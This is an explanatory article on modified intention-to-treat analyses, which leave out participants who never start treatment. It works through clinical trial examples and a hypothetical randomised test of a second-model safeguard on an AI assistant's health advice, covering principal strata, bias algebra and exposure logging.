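# Excluding users who never engage: modified intention-to-treat estimates in tests of AI safeguards

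## Participants who never start treatment, and users who never reach a feature

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets a treatment. A modified intention-to-treat analysis compares the two groups, or arms, after leaving out some participants, most often those who never started the treatment. Medical researchers use the method in drug trials, and technology companies do much the same in A/B tests, which are randomised experiments on product changes. A company testing a safeguard on an AI assistant also has to decide whether to leave anyone out.

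MIST2, the Second Multicenter Intrapleural Sepsis Trial, tested the clot-dissolving drug tPA on patients with an infection around the lungs. Patients received either tPA or a matching placebo for three days, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. *Using modified intention-to-treat as a principal stratum estimator for failure to initiate* (Kahan, White and colleagues, 2023) uses the trial to examine how analysts should handle a patient who joins but never receives a dose. In FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways to decide how much fluid patients need during emergency abdominal surgery, a few patients never started treatment because surgeons cancelled their operations after randomisation, when the patient had become too ill or the problem had cleared up by itself.

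The matching software test is invented, but it follows a pattern that *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) describes from work at Airbnb, in which only users who click a button experience the function behind it. Suppose an AI assistant has a health-advice feature that users open with a button. In the safeguard arm, a second model checks each piece of advice before the user sees it. In the control arm, the feature runs without the check. A month later, every user answers a questionnaire about how they would act on common symptoms, scored from 0 to 100. Only 5% of users ever press the button. Pressing it counts as engagement and corresponds to taking a first dose. The other 95% have used the same product in both arms.

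Each user in this test has two potential outcomes: the score they would get in the safeguard arm and the score they would get in the control arm. The safeguard's effect on that user is the difference between the two, which nobody can observe because each user is in only one arm. *Intention-to-Treat Comparisons in Randomized Trials* (Prentice and Aragaki, 2022) traces the early development of this definition to work by Rubin and Robins in the 1970s and 1980s. Randomisation makes it possible to estimate the average effect for a group, though not the effect on an individual. Because chance determines each user's arm, the arm is unrelated to the user's age, health or caution before the test. The control arm therefore shows, apart from chance differences, how the safeguard arm would have scored without the safeguard.

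An intention-to-treat (ITT) analysis keeps the groups as randomized, comparing everyone assigned to the safeguard with everyone assigned to the control arm, whether or not they engaged. A modified intention-to-treat (mITT) analysis excludes everyone who never engaged and compares the rest by assigned arm.

### Why analysts leave people out

Most of the appeal of excluding users who never engage is statistical. Suppose the safeguard raises the scores of the 5% of users who press the button by 2 points and does not affect anyone else. The average over all users then rises by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 point, which takes far more people to detect than 2 points. By the usual standards (a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each arm needs about 15.7 × σ²/δ² people, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the effect. If σ is 10 points, both among engaged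 users and among all users, detecting a 2-point effect takes about 390 engaged users per arm, and the company must randomise about 7,850 users per arm to find them. Detecting a 0.1-point effect takes about 157,000 users per arm, 20 times the number randomised for the 2-point effect.

The factor of 20 is 1 divided by the share of users who engage. Averaging over everyone shrinks the effect to a twentieth, which multiplies the number of users needed in the analysis by 400. But the all-user test can use all 20 of the users it takes to find one who engages, so it needs 20 times as many users overall. Deng and colleagues give the same rule of thumb, that at a triggering rate of 5%, analysing only the affected users cuts the variance of the estimate roughly twentyfold. (The trigger is the logged event, here the button press, that admits a user to the analysis.) *Triggering for Improved Sensitivity*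 (2020), a chapter in a handbook on online experiments, presents the method as a way to filter out noise from users whom the experiment could not have affected.

The saving in sample size from excluding these users depends on the outcome. Health questionnaire scores may well vary as much among people who never press the button as among those who do. But a count of harmful replies inside the feature is zero for everyone who never uses it, so those users add little noise. If harmful replies are rare, the saving almost vanishes.

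Apart from sample size, another reason to exclude these people is that the study's question doesn't apply to them. Fluid delivery during surgery is irrelevant to a patient who never has the surgery. Similarly, a team deciding whether its advice checker works wants to know about people whose advice it checked.

### Why statisticians distrust exclusions after randomisation

Randomisation makes the arms alike at the moment of assignment, but what people do afterwards may depend on which arm they are in. For example, if patients learn their arm before a trial begins, the sickest of those assigned to usual care might leave. Dropping everyone who never started would then leave the control arm healthier than the treatment arm, making the treatment look worse than it is. Permutt (2025), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) giving a personal view, argues that comparisons of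 all randomised patients are valid, while comparisons of subsets not formed by randomisation may be confounded, meaning that the groups may differ in something besides the treatment. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to a guideline for writing trial protocols, also recommends comparing all randomised patients for this reason, and adds that the danger grows when the arms differ in how often, or why, people fail to follow the treatment.

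The same problem arises with software. In *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2025) discuss online therapy programs, where researchers sometimes analyze only participants who at least started the program or finished two modules. They point out that this changes the population the result describes and can bias the result. If being assigned to an arm itself harmed someone, excluding that person removes evidence against the treatment.

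Permutt's second argument for ITT is that patients fail to take their medicine in ordinary life as well as in trials, so regulators and doctors should consider everyone who gets the prescription. But Permutt immediately questions which real-world conditions the trial resembles. The same doubt applies to the assistant. If the company later moves the button to the front page, the 5% figure and the 0.1 point will no longer describe the product.

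### What drug regulators accept

Most trial statisticians start from *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, a 1998 guideline known as E9. It was issued by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common standards. Under E9, the main analysis should come as close as possible to including every randomised patient. The guideline allows a few exceptions, which researchers must justify, including one for patients who took no trial medication. Excluding these patients can be reasonable, and still preserves the intention-to-treat principle, provided for example that the decision to begin treatment "could not be influenced by knowledge of the assigned treatment". MIST2 meets this condition because nobody involved knew who had the placebo. A test of an AI assistant meets it only if users cannot tell which arm they are in before they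 press the button.

ICH also distinguishes between trials meant to show that a treatment is better than its rival and trials meant to show that it is no worse. In the first kind, including people who did not comply usually makes the estimate smaller, so the error is on the cautious side. In the second, including them is no longer cautious, because it makes the arms look alike. A company that wants to show that its safeguard does not spoil the assistant's answers is running the second kind of trial. Because the safeguard does not touch 95% of users, an average over all users will look reassuring even if the safeguard does real damage inside the feature.

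Twenty-one years later the council added ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), which the American regulator, the FDA, reissued as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under the addendum, researchers should decide what they want to know before they choose a method. An estimand is a precise description of the effect a study aims to estimate. It specifies the treatments, the population, the outcome, the summary measure (such as a difference in averages) and how to handle intercurrent events. These are events after treatment begins that change what an outcome measurement means or whether it exists, such as a patient switching drugs or dying. Strictly, this definition doesn't cover people who never start treatment. Kahan and colleagues apply the term to them anyway, which is sensible because never starting raises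 the same question about what a patient's outcome shows about the treatment.

E9(R1) contains five strategies for intercurrent events, and each defines a different question for the assistant test. Under the treatment policy strategy, the analyst uses every user's score whether or not the event occurred, which is the ITT comparison. A hypothetical strategy targets the scores users would have had if the event had not occurred, which here means if all of them had pressed the button. FDA wants researchers to justify any such scenario, and this one would need strong justification because most users presumably had no health question to ask. A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. The analyst can count a patient who stops taking a drug because of its side effects as a treatment failure, but never using a feature is not obviously a failure. The while-on-treatment strategy counts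 only what happens in the period before the event, and a user who never starts has no such period.

The remaining strategy, principal stratum, restricts the population to people defined by what they *would* do under both arms. An mITT analysis resembles this strategy and can be mistaken for it. FDA warns against confusing such a group with the people who did or didn't have the event, such as stopping treatment, in the arm they were assigned. Those who stop on the new drug are often different people from those who stop on the control, so comparing the two groups mixes the effect of the treatment with the differences between the people.

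### The record in published trials

Deviations from the assigned treatment are close to universal. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* cites a review that found some in 98 of 100 trials from four leading medical journals. Explicit use of mITT is newer. *Modified intention to treat reporting in randomised controlled trials* (Abraha and Montedori, 2010) found 475 trials that used the term up to the end of 2006. In four leading general journals, the share rose from 0.3% of trials in 1997 to 7.9% in 2006. These counts miss trials in which researchers dropped patients without using the word "modified". *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect* covers 338 trials from 2011 to 2016, of which 117 (35%) had an mITT analysis.

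The label "modified intention-to-treat" can refer to many different exclusions. Abraha and Montedori found that 56% of the trials they reviewed excluded patients based on the treatment they had received, where the minimum could be one dose or six. Other exclusions removed patients who lacked a measurement or turned out not to have the disease, and 55% of the trials combined two or more kinds. Fletcher (2015) describes the main analysis of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, which required at least one dose, a measurement at the start and another one later. In Abraha and Montedori's sample, trials that excluded anyone dropped a median of 6% of patients, and for-profit companies had funded 88% of all the trials.

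Abraha, Cherubini and colleagues (2015), in *Deviation from intention to treat analysis in randomised trials and treatment effect*, found that mITT trials reported larger effects on average than ITT trials of similar treatments. They compared 118 mITT trials with 84 ITT trials from 50 published meta-analyses, using odds ratios, where a figure below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the odds ratio in an mITT trial was 0.83 times that in an ITT trial (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.96), and 0.80 times after adjustment for sample size, funding and other differences. Using the adjusted figure, an odds ratio of 0.75 in ITT trials would correspond to an average of 0.60 in mITT trials.

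The evidence that exclusion caused the gap is weaker. The study compares different trials, not the same trials analysed in two ways, and only seven of the 118 used the word "modified". The mITT trials also excluded few people. Among those that excluded anyone, the median was 3.4% of patients. In the ITT group, 44% of trials also had exclusions, with a median of 4.2%. A trial of roughly median size might have 126 patients per arm, with 42 bad outcomes under treatment and 50 under control, which gives an odds ratio of 0.76. Excluding four patients with bad outcomes from the treatment arm and four with good outcomes from the control arm, the combination that most favours the treatment, would lower the odds ratio to 0.65. That is still above the 0.61 that the average gap implies. Some trials exclude far more than the median, but part of the gap probably comes from the kind of trial in which researchers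 choose mITT.

A later study of rheumatoid arthritis trials, *Modified intention-to-treat analysis did not bias trial results* (2016), reached the opposite conclusion. The odds ratio was 3.76 in 37 mITT trials and 3.47 in 30 ITT trials (P = 0.60), with higher values favouring the treatment. But the evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the two confidence intervals imply that mITT odds ratios could be anywhere from about 0.80 to 1.46 times the ITT ones. That range includes the adjusted result of Abraha and colleagues, which is 1.25 when inverted to the same scale. Reviews of the wider literature have had little other evidence to use. Both *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* and *Extension of the Composite Quality Score (CQS) as an appraisal tool* rely on the 2015 study alone for this comparison. None of this research isolates patients who never took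 a first dose, so it cannot settle whether excluding them does any harm.

### Two vocabularies

Online experimenters and the statisticians who study non-compliance in trials worked on much of this separately and use different terms for it. Deng and colleagues match the two sets of terms, and the list here adds the equivalents in the assistant test.

| A/B testing | Causal inference | In the assistant test |
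|---|---|---|
| Treatment assignment | Instrumental variable | The random draw |
| Triggered user | Complier | A user who presses the button |
| Trigger-complement | Never-taker | A user who would not press it in either arm |
| Triggering counterfactual status | Compliance status, or principal stratum | What a user would do in each arm |
| Only triggered users can be affected | Exclusion restriction | The safeguard does nothing to users who stay out of the feature |
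| Only the treatment group can receive the active treatment | Strong monotonicity | No control user gets the check |
| Triggered average treatment effect | Complier (or local) average treatment effect | The effect on users who press the button |
| Overall average treatment effect | Intention-to-treat effect | The average effect over all users |
| Triggering probability | Principal score | A user's predicted chance of pressing the button |

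In causal inference, an always-taker is someone who gets the treatment whichever arm they are in. The assistant test has no always-takers, because the control arm doesn't offer the check. An *always engager*, who would press the button in either arm, is therefore a complier despite the similar name, because they get the check only if they are in the safeguard arm. A user who would press the button only in the safeguard arm, perhaps because a notice there says that a second model reviews the advice, is also a complier. An mITT analysis would count such users in the safeguard arm but not in the control arm, where they would not press the button.

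## What the comparison estimates once non-engagers are removed

Excluding everyone who never pressed the button leaves a group of engaged users in each arm. It isn't obvious whether subtracting the control group's average score from the safeguard group's measures an effect of the safeguard or, if it does, on which users. Kahan and colleagues answered this question for trials that exclude participants who never start treatment, and their argument applies almost unchanged to the health-advice test.

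### The estimand and the estimator

Let Z stand for a user's arm, with 1 for the safeguard arm and 0 for the control arm. Y(1) and Y(0) are the user's potential outcomes in those arms. Engagement also has two potential values. I(1) equals 1 if the user would press the button in the safeguard arm and 0 if they wouldn't, and I(0) does the same for the control arm. The estimand is then

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | I(1) = I(0) = 1]

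where E means an average and the vertical bar means "among users for whom". In words, it is the safeguard's average effect on always engagers, who would press the button in either arm. The expression only settles how to deal with people who don't engage, and researchers still have to specify the rest of the estimand.

The mITT estimator uses what the company can observe:

E[Y | Z = 1, I = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0, I = 1]

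Without brackets, Y is the score a user actually got and I is whether they pressed the button. In practice the analyst replaces the two E terms with sample averages. Although the two expressions look alike, the estimand selects users by what they would do in both arms, while the estimator selects them by what they did in the arm they were assigned to.

### Four kinds of user

Two potential values of engagement, each yes or no, make four combinations.

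| Stratum | Term used by Kahan and colleagues | Engages in the control arm? | Engages in the safeguard arm? | Where an mITT analysis includes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always engagers | Always initiators | Yes | Yes | Both arms |
| Safeguard-only engagers | Intervention initiators | No | Yes | Safeguard arm only |
| Control-only engagers | Control initiators | Yes | No | Control arm only |
| Never engagers | Never initiators | No | No | Neither arm |

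The idea of sorting people this way comes from Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*. They wanted a general method for comparing treatments that accounts for something that happens after assignment, and they saw the same structure in problems that statisticians had been handling separately, including non-compliance and outcomes cut off by death. The strata are useful because the random draw can't change them. An analyst who knew a user's stratum could therefore treat it as a baseline characteristic, like age, and compare the arms within it. The draw can change engagement itself, because a safeguard-only engager has I = 1 in one arm and I = 0 in the other.

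Randomisation balances every stratum between the arms, apart from chance. If the company could see each user's stratum, it could compare always engagers between the two arms, and that would be a randomised comparison. But each user is in only one arm, so the log records only whether they pressed the button in that arm. Someone who pressed it in the safeguard arm could be an always engager or a safeguard-only engager, and someone who pressed it in the control arm could be an always engager or a control-only engager.

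The mITT analysis compares one mixture of people with another. *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands* describes an estimand as what happens to the same set of patients under different treatments. A comparison of two mixtures fits that description only if the mixtures happen to contain the same people. If they don't, the result may not be the safeguard's effect on any group of users.

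### Why the estimate is unbiased when nobody engages in only one arm

If the test has no safeguard-only or control-only engagers, anyone who would press the button in one arm would also press it in the other, so I(1) = I(0) for every user. Kahan and colleagues show in three steps that the estimator equals the estimand in that case.

1. **Consistency.** This is the assumption that a user's observed score and engagement are the potential ones for the arm they are in. If Z = 1, then Y = Y(1) and I = I(1), and likewise for the control arm. The estimator becomes E[Y(1) | Z = 1, I(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | Z = 0, I(0) = 1].
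2. **Randomisation.** Chance decides Z, so Z is unrelated to any of the potential values. Users in the safeguard arm with I(1) = 1 have the same average Y(1) as all users with I(1) = 1, and the same reasoning applies to the control arm. The Z terms drop out, leaving E[Y(1) | I(1) = 1] − E[Y(0) | I(0) = 1].
3. **No one-arm engagers.** The users with I(1) = 1 are now exactly the users with I(0) = 1. Both averages therefore run over the always engagers, and the difference between them is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | I(1) = I(0) = 1].

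Only the last step depends on who engages. Without that step, the expression at the end of step 2 compares two different sets of people, however well the randomisation worked.

Consistency is usually a safe assumption in a software test, but it can fail. If a relative in the safeguard arm passes checked advice to a control user, the control user's score depends on the relative's arm as well as their own.

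If the assigned arm doesn't affect whether users engage, the set of users who will engage is already fixed at randomisation, although nobody knows yet who they are. Excluding the others a month later therefore leaves the same users as excluding them beforehand would have.

The proof doesn't involve the never engagers. The estimate for always engagers would be unbiased whether never engagers got no treatment or some treatment from outside the trial. The mITT analysis therefore doesn't need the exclusion restriction, the assumption that assignment has no effect on people who never receive the treatment. That assumption matters only when the company wants to turn the result into an effect on all users.

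### The bias when some users engage in only one arm

Kahan and colleagues say that the estimator is biased if the one-arm groups differ in their potential outcomes, but they don't give the size of the bias, which a little algebra can supply. Let p1 be the share of safeguard-only engagers among engaged users in the safeguard arm, and p0 the share of control-only engagers among engaged users in the control arm. Let m be a mean outcome, followed by a number for the arm (1 for safeguard, 0 for control) and a letter for the stratum: A for always engagers, S for safeguard-only engagers and C for control-only engagers. For example, m1S is the mean outcome of safeguard-only engagers in the safeguard arm.

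The mean among engaged users in the safeguard arm is a weighted average of two strata:

(1 − p1)m1A + p1m1S = m1A + p1(m1S − m1A)

In the control arm it is

(1 − p0)m0A + p0m0C = m0A + p0(m0C − m0A)

Subtracting the control mean from the safeguard mean gives

(m1A − m0A) + p1(m1S − m1A) − p0(m0C − m0A)

The part in the first bracket, m1A − m0A, is the effect on always engagers, which is the estimand. Everything else is bias:

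**bias = p1(m1S − m1A) − p0(m0C − m0A)**

Each arm contributes an error equal to the share of outsiders among its engaged users, multiplied by the difference between the outsiders' average and the always engagers' average in that arm. Suppose some cautious people press the button only because a notice in the safeguard arm mentions the second model. Cautious people may well score higher on a questionnaire about handling symptoms, whether or not the advice they receive is checked. They would then raise the safeguard arm's average, and an analyst who doesn't know about them would attribute the increase to the check.

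This can happen even if the check changes nobody's score. A larger test only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, because p1, p0 and the means don't depend on how many users the company randomises.

The safeguard arm's error is zero if there are no safeguard-only engagers, or if they score the same on average as always engagers who have the safeguard. The same is true of the control arm, for control-only engagers and always engagers who don't have the safeguard. Two non-zero errors can also cancel. This happens, for example, if safeguard-only and control-only engagers each make up a tenth of the engaged users in their arm and score five points below the always engagers there. If the safeguard-only engagers instead scored five points above, the errors would add up.

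Relying on cancellation would be unwise because the gaps depend on the outcome. Errors that cancel for questionnaire scores may not cancel for complaints or harmful replies, even among the same users. If the test has no one-arm engagers, the estimate is unbiased for every outcome.

The formula also shows that the bias depends on how each one-arm group compares with the always engagers in its own arm. Kahan and colleagues attribute the bias to differences between safeguard-only and control-only engagers. But even if the users in those two groups were identical, the estimate could still be off, either because one group was larger or because the safeguard affected them differently from always engagers.

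A safeguard will often plausibly push engagement in only one direction. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes a similar assumption about survival in a telecare trial, where the strata are people who would survive only with telecare, only without it, either way or in neither case. If telecare never causes a death, everyone who survives in the control arm would have survived in either arm, while the survivors in the telecare arm may also include people who would have died without it. Likewise, if a notice about the safeguard attracts some users and puts nobody off, p0 is zero. Every engaged user in the control arm is then an always engager, and the bias is reduced to p1(m1S − m1A) but not eliminated.

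### Two conditions, and four trials that test them

A user's stratum can't be observed, so Kahan and colleagues turn the assumption into two questions that researchers can answer from what they know about a trial. The first is whether they can tell who started in each arm. The second is whether it is reasonable to believe that the arm did not influence who started. An mITT analysis is justified only if the answer to both is yes. Kahan and colleagues apply these questions to four trials.

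| Trial | Comparison | What counts as not starting | Observable in both arms? | Unaffected by the arm? | Is mITT suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIST2 | tPA or placebo, double-blind | Received no dose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FLO-ELA | Fluids guided by a heart monitor or by clinical judgement, open-label | Surgery cancelled | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| COPERS | Group course for chronic pain or usual care, open-label | Attended no session of the course | No | Cannot be checked | No |
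| SWAP | Group weight-loss programme or sessions with a nurse, open-label | Attended no session | Yes | Doubtful | No |

MIST2 meets the condition I(1) = I(0) because it was blinded. If someone had secretly swapped the vials of tPA and placebo, the same patients would have started treatment. The condition must hold for each patient, so it is stronger than having equal numbers of non-starters in the two arms.

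Blinding gives this protection only until the treatment can begin to act. After the first dose, a patient may stop because of a side effect of the drug, and stopping then depends on the arm even if the patient never guesses which arm they are in. An analyst who excluded everyone with less than the full three days of treatment would lose the protection, even though the trial was still blinded. Emsley (2026), in *Principal Stratum estimands*, adds that the trial must record who starts the placebo as carefully as who starts the drug.

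Likewise, in the assistant test, hiding the check keeps only the first press of the button from depending on the arm. Users have seen the advice by the time they press again, so later presses can depend on the arm.

**FLO-ELA** is harder to judge because the trial was not blind. Its outcome is the number of days a patient spends alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after randomisation. Ideally, patients would have been randomised when surgery began, so that hardly any operations could be cancelled afterwards, but these are emergencies and the monitoring equipment takes time to prepare. According to *Statistical analysis plan for Fluid Optimisation in Emergency Laparotomy (FLO-ELA) Trial* (Walker, Forbes and colleagues, 2026), hospitals randomised patients as close as possible to the start of anaesthesia, typically when the patient reached the operating suite. That left a short period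 in which a surgeon could still cancel the operation.

Kahan and colleagues give two reasons to think that the arm didn't affect these decisions. Surgeons mostly didn't know the patient's arm until surgery started. And cancelling an emergency operation is so serious that surgeons do it only after a major change in the patient's condition, not because of how the team planned to measure out fluids. The second reason is stronger. Walker and colleagues describe the trial as open-label for surgical staff, so some surgeons may have known the arm, but it is very hard to imagine one cancelling a life-saving operation because of a heart monitor. Although the trial was complete in July 2026, its registry entry, ISRCTN's *A clinical trial of blood flow optimisation for patients who have emergency bowel surgery* (2017), still had no results, so the number of cancellations in each arm could not yet be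 checked.

Among patients who never started treatment, the FLO-ELA plan excludes only those whose surgery was cancelled. Some patients in the monitoring arm had their operation, but the team never switched on the monitor. Walker and colleagues keep these patients in the analysis, in the arm they were assigned to. The plan uses the principal stratum strategy for cancelled surgery and the treatment policy strategy for everything else. This makes sense because surgery can be cancelled in either arm, whereas a failure to start the planned monitoring can occur only in the monitoring arm. Excluding patients whose monitoring never started would remove them from that arm without removing their counterparts from the control arm.

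A company testing a safeguard will face the same choice. It can exclude users who never press the button from both arms, but it should keep users who press it and get unchecked advice because the second model timed out, since the control arm has no second model.

When only one arm of a trial is offered something to start, non-engagers can be identified only in that arm. *Novel Three-Day, Community-Based, Nonpharmacological Group Intervention for Chronic Musculoskeletal Pain (COPERS)* (Taylor, Carnes and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomised 703 adults with long-term pain. Of these, 403 were offered a group course on managing pain, and 300 received usual care. Both groups got a relaxation CD. Of the 403, 67 (17%) never came to a course. Because the arms were alike at the start, about 50 of the 300 controls would presumably have stayed away too, but there is no way to tell which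 ones because they were not offered the course.

Dropping the 67 absentees would mean comparing 336 people who came with 300 controls, some of whom would not have come if offered the course. The formula then counts every control as engaged, so the controls who would have stayed away count as control-only engagers, and p0 is about 17%. If people in the worst pain were the most likely to stay away, the course would look better than it was. Taylor and colleagues avoided this problem by using an ITT analysis. They found no clear effect on disability after a year. The course group scored 1.0 point lower on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9 lower to 3.0 higher.

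COPERS fails on observability, and better blinding would not have fixed that. Whether someone would attend if offered a place may well be a stable fact about them, but the trial never offered controls a place, so it could not identify which of them would have attended. A safeguard test has the same problem if the company logs engagement only when the second model reviews a reply, because that never happens in the control arm.

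The SWAP trial, published as *Randomised controlled trial and economic evaluation of a task-based weight management group* (McRobbie, Hajek and colleagues, 2019), assigned 221 obese adults in London to eight weekly group sessions and 109 to four sessions with a practice nurse, and recorded attendance in both arms. According to the full trial report (McRobbie, 2016), participants knew which programme they had been given. The first session came 7 to 14 days after randomisation, so they had at least a week to decide whether that programme was worth attending.

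People who dislike groups might have gone to the nurse but not to the group, and people who find a nurse's advice dull might have done the reverse, so the trial could have had one-arm engagers of both kinds. The attendance figures also suggest, though not conclusively, that some people would have engaged in only one arm. McRobbie and colleagues report that 79% of the group arm and 69% of the nurse arm attended at least half of their sessions. Given the size of the trial, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0 to 20 percentage points. Attending half the sessions also isn't the same as attending one, but more of the group arm met this standard despite having to attend four sessions, compared with two in the nurse arm.

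Even if attendance had been similar in the two arms, the comparison could still have been biased, for example if ten people would come only to the group and ten others only to the nurse. Unequal rates are evidence against the assumption, as Kahan and colleagues point out, but equal rates can't prove it, so the case for the assumption has to rest mainly on how people come to start or not start.

For that reason, they ask researchers to name the principal stratum strategy when defining the estimand in the published report. The methods should state who was excluded, that the estimate assumes nobody would start treatment in one arm but not the other, and why the assumption is believable in that trial. They also think the method could work for other events that the treatment doesn't influence, such as death in some palliative care trials.

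### The objection that nobody can see a stratum

Some statisticians distrust such estimands altogether. Heinrich and colleagues note that no one can observe whether the same person would have the event under both treatments, so deciding who belongs to the stratum takes assumptions that no data can test. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that the effect applies to an unknown part of the population, possibly very small or even empty, and that it's unclear how a decision-maker should use it.

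In a panel discussion recorded in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen made the same complaint, using the example of an HIV vaccine's effect on the amount of virus in people who would become infected with or without it. He said that nobody knows who those people are, and that nobody will know who they are in the next population either. Devan Mehrotra, who had used this estimand for the main analysis of a vaccine trial, defended it.

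One reply is that the same limit applies to every causal effect. Rubin points out that even in a randomised experiment with two treatments, nobody can observe both of a person's potential outcomes. If that ruled out principal strata, it would also rule out the ordinary average effect. This reply is correct but incomplete. Randomisation alone is enough for the average effect on everyone, but, as step 3 of the proof shows, the effect on a principal stratum also requires an assumption about what people would have done in an arm they were not in.

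For people who never start, a better reply is that the stratum is visible if the arm has no influence on engagement. Everyone who presses the button is then an always engager, and everyone who doesn't is a never engager. The remaining dispute is whether this button, in this test, could have attracted different people in the two arms. Engineers can largely answer that by checking what users see before they press it. The same reply fails in the vaccine example, because a vaccine that works changes who gets infected.

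It also answers the worry about decisions. A company deciding whether to run the check on health advice doesn't need to predict who the always engagers are, because they identify themselves by pressing the button. Tchetgen Tchetgen remarks that behaviour often changes once a trial's results are out, and this is harder to dismiss. If the company advertises the safeguard after a successful test, people who would never have pressed the button before may start to, and the test doesn't estimate the effect on them.

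## Recording engagement in the arm without the safeguard

An mITT analysis needs a record of who engaged in each arm. A software company can log almost everything its users do, but it may lack this record for the control arm, because engineers often write logging code as part of the new feature, which that arm doesn't have. Whether the company can identify engaged users in the control arm depends on which step of the user's path it records.

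### Five stages on the way to treatment

*Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Apple, uses the example of a shopping app. A store wants to know whether adding a video to a product's page changes sales. To watch the video, a user needs the latest version of the app, which must download a configuration file that rearranges the page. The user then has to open the page and press play. The paper divides this path into five stages and recommends logging all of them.

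| Stage | In the shopping app | In the health-advice test | Can the company log it alike in both arms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Users with the latest version | Users whose app has the health-advice feature | Yes |
| Allocated | Users drawn into the experiment and assigned to an arm | The same | Yes |
| Activated | Users whose app has the configuration for their arm | Users whose app has the settings that switch on the check | Not if only one arm needs a download |
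| Triggered | Users who open the product page | Users who press the button | Yes |
| Treated | Users who play the video | Users whose advice the second model checks | No |

The arm can't affect who is in the targeted and allocated groups. Requiring the latest version may favour keen users, which limits how far the result generalises, but it favours them equally in both arms. Counting users at the trigger is also fair, because both arms have the product page and users open it before they can see any difference. A user whose download failed can still open the page, and so can trigger without having activated.

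The comparison can go wrong at activation because only treated users can have a failed download. The control arm keeps the old page and needs no video file. If the analyst drops the treated users whose download failed, the control arm still contains people whose download would have failed. Wong and colleagues point out that a weak wifi signal could both block the download and be associated with lower sales. The remaining treated users would then spend more on average than the controls even if the video had no effect.

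The health-advice test could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the check raises scores by 2 points wherever it runs, but the settings fail to arrive for 10% of engaged users in the safeguard arm. Suppose also that such users score 6 points lower than the others, with or without the check. Dropping them removes low scorers from the safeguard arm only. Their counterparts still lower the control average by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points, so the estimated effect is 2.6 points instead of 2. Keeping them gives an estimate of 1.8 points, which is closer to 2 and is the true effect of assigning engaged users to a check that reaches 90% of them.

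This second comparison, between all triggered users by assigned arm, assumes that the arm doesn't affect who reaches the page. Wong and colleagues recommend it and describe it as always valid, but they also advise checking whether a slow new feature is driving people away. The comparison also requires a log that starts before the download. If the company can recognise users only once the file has arrived, it has to compare everyone allocated, which estimates the effect of allowing an app to download the file. A company could avoid much of this trouble by having control apps download a file of the same size that changes nothing, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

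### Exposure logs

An exposure log records when a user reaches the point where the arms differ. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) describes PlanOut, a tool that runs online experiments and logs exposure automatically. When the product's code calls PlanOut to determine which version to show a user, PlanOut logs the experiment's name, the input data and the values it assigned. The code has to make this call for control users too, so both arms produce entries.

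Where engineers put that request determines who counts as engaged. If the assistant requests the user's arm when the app opens, everyone gets an entry, and the log doesn't show which 5% of users press the button. If it requests the arm immediately after the press, the log lists the engaged users in both arms.

The experiment can affect who engages even when the log is complete. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020), which deals with users who influence one another, assumes that triggering doesn't depend on a user's own arm or anyone else's. Someone in the safeguard arm might recommend the health feature to a friend in the control arm because its answers seem careful. The log would record the friend's button press correctly, but the friend would not have pressed the button without the experiment.

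### Running the safeguard silently

Pressing the button is a broad trigger, because the second model may approve most advice without changing it. Counterfactual logging identifies the smaller group of users whose experience the safeguard would change. In each arm, the system records whether the other arm's version would have acted differently.

Many safeguards on assistants rely on a classifier, a model that sorts messages into categories such as harmful and harmless. To log counterfactually, the company runs the same classifier, with the same threshold, on the messages in both arms. When the classifier flags a message in the safeguard arm, the assistant acts on the result, for example by blocking a reply. In the control arm, the system only records the flag, and the user sees the ordinary reply. The analyst then compares users in the two arms for whom the classifier flagged at least one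 message.

The gain in precision can be large. Suppose the check would change the advice of only a quarter of the users who press the button. An average effect of 2 points among all engaged users then means an average of 8 points among that quarter. If the standard deviation is still 10 points, the usual formula gives about 25 affected users per arm. To find them, the company would need about 100 engaged users per arm instead of 390.

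Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, describe a version of this method for an online retailer testing a new model for ranking product photos. In each arm, the page shows the photos as ranked by that arm's model, and the other model ranks the same photos in the background. A visit counts as triggered if the two rankings differ. The retailer can compute the background ranking during the visit or later, from stored records.

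Recording engagement takes more care with an assistant than with a page of photos. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two replies to the same request will differ even if the safeguard did nothing. Comparing the text would mark nearly every request as affected, so the log should record the classifier's decision instead. Only the classifier's first firing for each user is comparable between the arms. After that, a user in the safeguard arm may rephrase a blocked request or give up, while a control user carries on as before, and their conversations are no longer similar.

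Silent logging also raises an ethical problem when the classifier looks for signs of self-harm. A company running the classifier live in the control arm would know at the time that particular users were in danger and would do nothing. Running it later on stored conversations avoids this, but the company has still withheld the safeguard from those users.

### The cost of checking every request

A large retailer may have billions of visits a day, and finding every trigger means running a second model on all of them. This would have cost tens of millions of dollars on the platform that Das and colleagues studied. They propose checking only a random sample of visits to each product.

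Their method replaces the yes-or-no trigger with a trigger intensity, r, the share of a product's visits on which the two models disagree. (They randomise products, but the same method works for randomised customers.) They then fit the equation

y = β₀ + β₁r + β₂Tr + noise

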